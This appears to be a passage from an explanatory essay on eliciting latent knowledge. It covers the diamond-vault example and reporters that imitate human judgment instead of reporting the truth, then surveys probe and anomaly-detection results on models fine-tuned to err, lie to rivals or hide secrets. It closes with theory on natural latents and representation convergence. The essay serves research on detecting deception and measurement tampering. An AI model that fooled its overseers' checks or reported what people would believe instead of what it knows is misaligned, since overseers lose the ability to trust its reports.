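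Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a perfect fake, and people would approve of the predicted video. But the predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its computation to predict that video for the right reasons. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this latent knowledge by training a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

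People can supply training answers only for scenes they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers. The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to a human concept and uses it to answer. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

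| What happens | What the camera shows | People's answer: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens and takes it | A crooked photo | No | No | No |
| A thief alters the camera's signal undetectably and takes the diamond | The diamond | No reliable answer | No | Yes |

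The reporters agree on the first three scenes, so those scenes leave the odds between them unchanged. Even after a thousand more scenes like these, the outcome would still depend entirely on which reporter the training process favoured at the start. If the fourth scene gets into the training data by mistake, people will label it "yes". A learner that expected 1% of labels to be random errors would treat that one label as 99 to 1 evidence for the human simulator.

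The robot that could not tell "avoid the laptop" from "avoid the corner" had the same kind of problem, but its owner could solve it by moving the laptop. In this case, people don't know the right answer in the one scene that would show which explanation is correct.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy as soon as they can describe a possible case in which it fails, however unusual. One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers, such as a person who secretly plans a trick, operates the vault and then records what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these scenes wrong. But a reporter that simulates an ideal viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would match all the labels and still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

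If labels can't separate the reporters, training could favour the direct translator by, for example, penalising complexity. The human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. However, those definitions may grow with the predictor, while the human model stays the same size. If simulating a person takes a billion parameters and translation takes 1% of the predictor's parameter count, translation is simpler for a predictor with 10 billion parameters, because it needs only 100 million. With a trillion-parameter predictor, translation needs 10 billion and is more complex than simulation.

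Penalising computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to reason from the video from scratch. This fails if the training scenes are easy to reason about, but the report leaves open whether a well-chosen set of hard scenes could make the penalty work.

Training could also require consistency between answers. For example, in two almost identical thefts, the thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, and in one of them the picture later tears. A human simulator would report only the theft with the torn picture, and training could penalise this inconsistency. The counterexample is a reporter whose answers are chosen to look consistent on every check people can apply. If the predictor is complicated enough, maintaining a consistent false story might take less computation than translating, though Christiano and colleagues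 call this argument "very far from watertight".

ARC then invited other people to propose solutions. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000.

### Which premises can be denied

Even if every counterexample is valid, real networks may not behave this way. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Researchers study the worst case because a method that works on today's systems may fail with little warning once systems can outsmart people. That is a reason to look for a solution that always works, but it doesn't make any particular failure likely. In the ELK report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and he and his two coauthors were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or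 5% of the remaining difficulty.

One can also argue that the concepts will not differ much. If the predictor has a simple feature for "the diamond is in the room", translation is easy. Researchers could read Othello-GPT's board with a linear probe once they had found the right variables, and language models learn from human text, which should make their concepts more like ours. Christiano and colleagues agree that a machine is unlikely to represent the world only in terms of fundamental physics. They are more worried about messy internal computations that match no human abstraction.

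The remaining premise is that training would find the human simulator at least as easily as the translator. This seems doubtful for a network that has only predicted video, because it would have to learn human reasoning from scratch. It is more plausible for a language model, which has learned to predict what people write and so probably represents what they believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people in a past era believed pointed almost at right angles to a probe for truth. The truth probe may partly track how plausible a statement sounds, according to the paper, but the result suggests that a reporter could find separate features for truth and human belief and learn to use either.

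### Alice, Bob and a vault in Python

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's answer was the true sum with its first digit raised by one. The researchers then trained linear probes only on Alice's easy questions, where the correct answer and the model's own answer are the same, so a probe could learn to track either.

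The probes were tested on Bob's hard questions and scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, which closes about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to answer.

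This result is encouraging for the direct translator, but the conditions were favourable. The models had a small amount of extra training on questions whose answers people already know. The best method closed 76% of the gap when the researchers fine-tuned the models by adding low-rank changes, and 69% when they fine-tuned all of the parameters.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) models the vault as short Python programs. Each program starts with a list containing a "Diamond" object. Code for a robber and a protector changes the list, and three checks then measure the shine, hardness and printed name of its contents. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and the protector's code has rigged the shine and name checks, so all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

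The researchers wanted to turn a model that predicts the results of the checks into one that detects the diamond. They gave it 5,000 programs without tampering and 20,000 others. In a tenth of the 20,000, every check passed although the diamond was missing, but they did not tell the model which ones. On most of the paper's four datasets, the new methods did better than simple baselines but fell short of the best possible performance.

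A less ambitious approach is to detect when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, without working out the right answer. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using this to separate predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. Mallen and colleagues trained a detector on the probes' scores for Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many more detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

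### When something else stands out more than truth

Recent stress tests show why good results on standard questions may not carry over. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. Changing a solution's tense altered most methods' accuracy by less than two percentage points, but mentioning that a character agreed with the solution lowered it by more than ten. The second distraction resembles the one in the vault because both concern what somebody believes.

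The effect was stronger with politicians' statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The methods included probes trained on easy questions with known answers and others that used no labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they can't check the answers.

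More encouragingly, a probe trained only on which of two numbers is larger could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 in a model with 8 billion.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the ambiguity in a simple game. A prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the secret number and the required answer are always the same. Jayabahu trained a probe for truth on these conversations alone, using a version of Google's Gemma that had learned through rewards to always lie to rivals. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006.

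For rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that scores 0.006 at detecting the truth scores 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 at detecting the required answer. The model still seemed to represent the truth, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation detected it perfectly, with a score of 1.000. Shared labels don't always produce this reversal. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, the probe trained on allies still tracked the truth fairly well, scoring 0.815 and 0.969.

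The remedy in this experiment would not help with the vault, because it requires correct labels for the conversations where the model lies. The remedy also used about twice as many examples. Because the prompt stated the secret number, the probe may have been reading a copy of the input rather than anything the model had worked out.

It can also be unclear whether a model that answers wrongly knows the right answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers often establish what a model believes in one context and assume that it believes the same in another, although a new prompt can change the belief. One way around this is to train models to hide a known fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained some models to write as if the user were female but to deny knowing the user's gender.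 The most effective techniques for exposing such secrets involved writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. However, a fact like this needs little translation into human terms, because people already have the concept of gender.

Training models to be more honest raises the same question of what they have learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a standard set of chat examples gave high honesty scores, but a version of the same data from the Chinese model DeepSeek had little effect. The models may have learned non-Chinese values from the original data instead of a general habit of honesty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the first one knows. The second persona could still learn to report what people would believe, as could an activation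 oracle.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Developers can tell the model where people's mistakes in the training data come from instead of trying to remove them. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When they later use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any described in the training prompts.

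In one test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it, where s measured how much the evaluator liked agreement and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. If all values of s are equally common, accepting a wrong answer also earns 1 on average, so a model without information about s can't increase its average reward by rejecting it. With that information, a model can learn to reject wrong answers when s is below 1 and accept them when it is above 1.

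After training the model, the researchers told it that its evaluator did not favour agreement at all. It then accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. But the method was unreliable, since three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

In a second test, the researchers trained models on politically slanted articles, with or without a label for the slant, and then asked them for unbiased answers. The model trained with labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the one trained without them. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop.

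People could check the answers in both tests and could describe how each evaluator went wrong. In the vault example, a developer might describe an evaluator who cannot be fooled. The direct translator would satisfy that evaluator, but the model might instead simulate the most careful person it can represent. That person would still know nothing about the attack on the transistors.

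## When translation between two sets of concepts is guaranteed

The direct translator can work only if the predictor's model contains something that corresponds to "the diamond is in the room". De Blanc's method has a similar limit, because it finds the best available map between two ontologies even when no good map exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure, without knowing how another agent's model works, that its own concept has a counterpart in that model.

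Concepts can be treated as latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of two agents who predict the same series of numbers equally well. One treats the numbers as rolls of a biased die, so its latent variable is the bias. The other uses a complicated neural network, whose latent variables may look nothing like a bias. They would offer the same odds on any bet about the numbers, so no one can tell from their predictions whether their latent variables differ.

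### Two conditions

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents observe, and let Λ be a latent variable in one agent's model. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.
2. Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

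Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any small chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

As an exact example, suppose two cameras photograph a mug that is equally likely to be red or blue. Both photos show the colour, and each has a 50% chance of containing a reflection, independently of the other. The colour is a natural latent because either photo reveals it (redundancy) and the photos are independent given the colour (mediation). The colour together with the first photo's reflection also satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because the second photo gives no information about whether the first contains a reflection.

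The theorem applies when a person and a machine assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and both of their latents satisfy mediation. The person's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the machine's, whatever the machine's latent is, if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent is enough because each value of the machine's latent fixes a single value of the person's. When the machine's latent is held at one value, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation. The person's latent can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two calculations always agree. Since the calculations are independent, they can always agree only if the result is the same every time.

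For the converse, the machine could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent. Both choices satisfy mediation, because once one variable is fixed, it has no variation left to share with the other. A guarantee for every possible machine must cover both choices, so the person's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result holds even for machines with strange concepts. Suppose the machine has no variable for the mug's colour, but records whether the first photo has a reflection and whether that photo is "odd", meaning either red with a reflection or blue without one. Neither record alone gives any information about the colour, but together they determine it, since an odd photo with a reflection is red and an odd photo without one is blue. The reflection has the same role here as the turn did in translating Othello-GPT's board.

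The guarantee only covers translation from the machine's latent to the person's, because the machine's may contain details that the person's doesn't, just as Liverpool's student records contained a distinction that Cardiff's lacked. If both latents are natural, though, each is a function of the other.

### Noisy evidence

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the redundancy error ε_red as the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing only one of the parts. The mediation error ε_med measures how far the machine's latent is from explaining all the dependence between the parts. The uncertainty about the person's latent that remains for someone who knows the machine's is then at most

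ε_med + 2ε_red.

Suppose that each photo now shows only a colour, and that each independently shows the wrong one 10% of the time. The true colour still explains all the dependence between the photos, but it is no longer redundant. Someone who sees one photo still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the true colour, because

0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47.

The theorem allows up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty after translation, so it guarantees almost nothing about a variable that contains only one bit. Translation can fail in this example. A machine that uses the first photo's apparent colour as its latent predicts the photos as well as the person does, but even the best translation of that latent gives the wrong colour 10% of the time.

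No other variable is an exact natural latent here. All four colour combinations can occur, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from either photo alone. A constant can't explain why the photos agree 82% of the time.

More evidence in each part solves the problem. If each camera takes nine photos with independent errors, the colour shown in most of them is wrong less than once in a thousand times. Either set of nine leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the colour, and the bound falls to about 0.02. For the same reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches of 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate observation. Either batch gives a good estimate of the die's bias, which a single roll can't.

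In a worked example, a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The variable to translate is whether the first batch contained more heads or more tails. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, nearly all from coins whose bias is close to one half. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, a more careful calculation halves the bound to 0.058 bits.

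### Applying the theorem to demonstrations

The approximate version relaxes mediation and redundancy, but it still requires the person and the machine to make the same predictions, and people and robots often don't. Alice overlooked the unlocked buildings on her way to the bakery, so her predictions about them differed from those of the robot, which had a complete map. The theorem might apply to the two of them if she learned about the doors, but the robot needs to interpret what she did before then.

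The agents must also observe the same X₁ and X₂, although Wentworth and Lorell allow their other observations to differ. A person and a robot looking at the same table may roughly meet this condition for the positions of large objects, but they don't meet it for the temperature of a cup of coffee if the robot has no heat sensor.

Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the situations about which the two agents agree. The robot arm described earlier learned to move a tissue bag filmed by the left camera and a snack bag filmed by the right one. In its training data, the instruction (X₁) and the camera view (X₂) each determine the other, so "which task" and "which camera" are both natural latents and translate perfectly, with "left camera" meaning "tissue bag". When the researchers swapped the cameras, this translation gave the wrong task every time. Similarly, green and grue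 are the same concept for every emerald examined before t.

Similarly, a person's preferences are a natural latent over two batches of her demonstrations only if each batch determines them on its own. In the coffee example with the laptop in the far corner, each batch determines the sum of the two weights but not the split between them. The sum is an approximate natural latent, so a robot that explains her paths well must represent it in some form. She cares about the split, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot represents it.

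People also care about things that leave few traces. If a drop of coffee gets under a key and the laptop still looks and works as before, the damage may matter to its owner even though no camera can detect it. Swapping the vault's diamond for a perfect fake is a more extreme case. Other things people care about leave a trace in only one place, like a scratch on the side of a mug, so they fail redundancy when X₁ and X₂ are views from opposite sides.

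When the theorem applies, it shows that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The function from one latent to the other may also be too complicated to learn from a few examples. In the vault example, a guarantee would mean that a direct translator is possible, but it would not make training favor a direct translator over a human simulator.

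### Concepts as a well-organised library

Information found in only one place has a role in condensation, a related theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. *Condensation*, Abram Demski's introduction to the theory, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the less text fetched in total, the better.

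Ordinary data compression minimises the length of the whole record, even if the result must be unpacked before anyone can use it to answer a question. Condensation minimises the work needed to answer each possible set of questions. For example, a notebook on differential equations should be tagged with both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because copying its contents into two specialised notebooks would create extra work whenever someone asked about both subjects.

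The original photos of the mug, with accurate colours and random reflections, illustrate how this favours some concepts over others. Suppose a visitor can ask what is in the first photo, the second, or both. The table gives the number of bits the clerk must fetch.

| Notebooks | First photo | Second photo | Both photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One for each photo | 2 | 2 | 4 |
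| One for the colour and one for each reflection | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each photo contains two bits of information and the pair contains three, so no library can do better than the last row. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. The notebook for the colour contains the natural latent, and each of the other two contains what is particular to one photo. Demski believes that the theory of natural latents leaves out such particulars, while condensation gives them their own variables. With a longer list of questions, condensation can also include concepts shared by only some of the answers.

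Eisenstat proved that any two approximately efficient condensations of the same data have approximately equivalent variables, so agents who organise the data well can translate between their concepts. Noise makes an efficient condensation harder to build. Suppose each photo of an object shows the wrong colour 10% of the time. Storing the true colour in a shared variable takes one bit, and recording whether a given photo is wrong takes another 0.47. Working out which colour that photo shows then requires reading 1.47 bits, although the answer contains only one bit of information.

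The theorem applies to agents who organise answers to the same questions. A robot that only has to move mugs safely and an owner who also uses the laptop for work have different lists of questions, so an efficient library for one may lack notebooks that the other needs. Condensation therefore allows concepts to depend on what an agent wants to know. This may make it fit the robot cases better than a theory based only on shared observations, but it does not guarantee translation between agents with different lists.

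### Evidence that networks converge

Neither theorem shows that people or neural networks use such concepts. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that they do. Under this hypothesis, the information about a system that is relevant far from it usually fits into a short summary, people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones.

Wentworth and Lorell give two theoretical reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence between two parts of the world, so a system that can pass on only limited information should tend to keep it. It is also the largest variable that can be learned from either part alone, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. They also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed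 down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Xu and Tenenbaum's model also implies this.

Part of their evidence about AI comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. The representations of language models and vision networks also became more alike as the models improved.

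Huh and colleagues compared a language model with a vision network using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption. They then counted how many picture–caption pairs had their picture in the first list and their caption in the second. They suggest that the lists overlap more for better models because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They acknowledge that differences between senses may limit convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

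Later studies found problems with the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wide networks have many dimensions relative to the number of examples, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated representations. Deep networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be a fluke. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings between pictures and captions many times, recalculated the score each time, and took a high value τ from the shuffled scores as the new zero:

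s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

A raw score s of 0.4 becomes 0.14 if τ is 0.3. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the examples at once. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by the overlap between nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

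Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may simply be the only other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in step with the collection, keeping it at 1% of the total. They also found that recent language models no longer became more similar to a vision network as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

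Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the original picture, so passing the same test requires finer agreement. That explains some of the fall, but probably not all of it, because pairs of networks of the same type, such as two language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same enlarged collections.

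Shi and colleagues also challenge the correction that weakened the overall trend. Searching for the best match between layers raises the chance level by different amounts for different networks, so correcting for the search can hide a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

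*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers another possible sign of overall convergence. It compares networks by the shortest set of links that connects all the examples. This test adds little to the earlier evidence about neighbours, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an example to its nearest neighbour.

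Representations can also be similar for reasons other than learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes the similarity remaining after training to shared architecture and shared patterns in the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

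### What similarity scores can say about translation

The theory of natural latents offers a partial explanation for why pictures and captions share mainly coarse categories. If X₁ is a picture of a car and X₂ is its caption, only information in both can be a natural latent. The picture shows the car's pose, which a short caption rarely mentions, and the caption may name the car's model when the picture doesn't make it clear. Koepke and colleagues describe a vision network that matches cars by pose and a language model that matches them by car model.

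Longer captions should then bring the networks closer together, and at first they did. But the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, with the networks still much less similar than two vision networks were to each other, so missing information can't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network represent fine details consistently but arrange them differently.

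Translation can still be possible when two sets of concepts arrange the same photos differently. For the machine that records reflections and "odd" photos, a red photo with a reflection differs from a red photo without one in both records, but from any blue photo in only one. The two kinds of red photo are therefore further from each other in the machine's code than from the blue ones. A test based on distances would suggest that the machine has no concept of colour, although its two records together determine the colour exactly.

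*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects more generally that nobody can assess whether representations converge without first specifying which differences between them count. Teaching a robot requires that the person's concept be recoverable from the robot's representation in new situations as well as familiar ones. Shared neighbours are only indirect evidence of this, and most of the evidence compares networks with each other rather than with people. The language models in *The Grounding Gap* resembled each other more than they resembled people, so agreement between two networks may be weak evidence that a person would agree with either.
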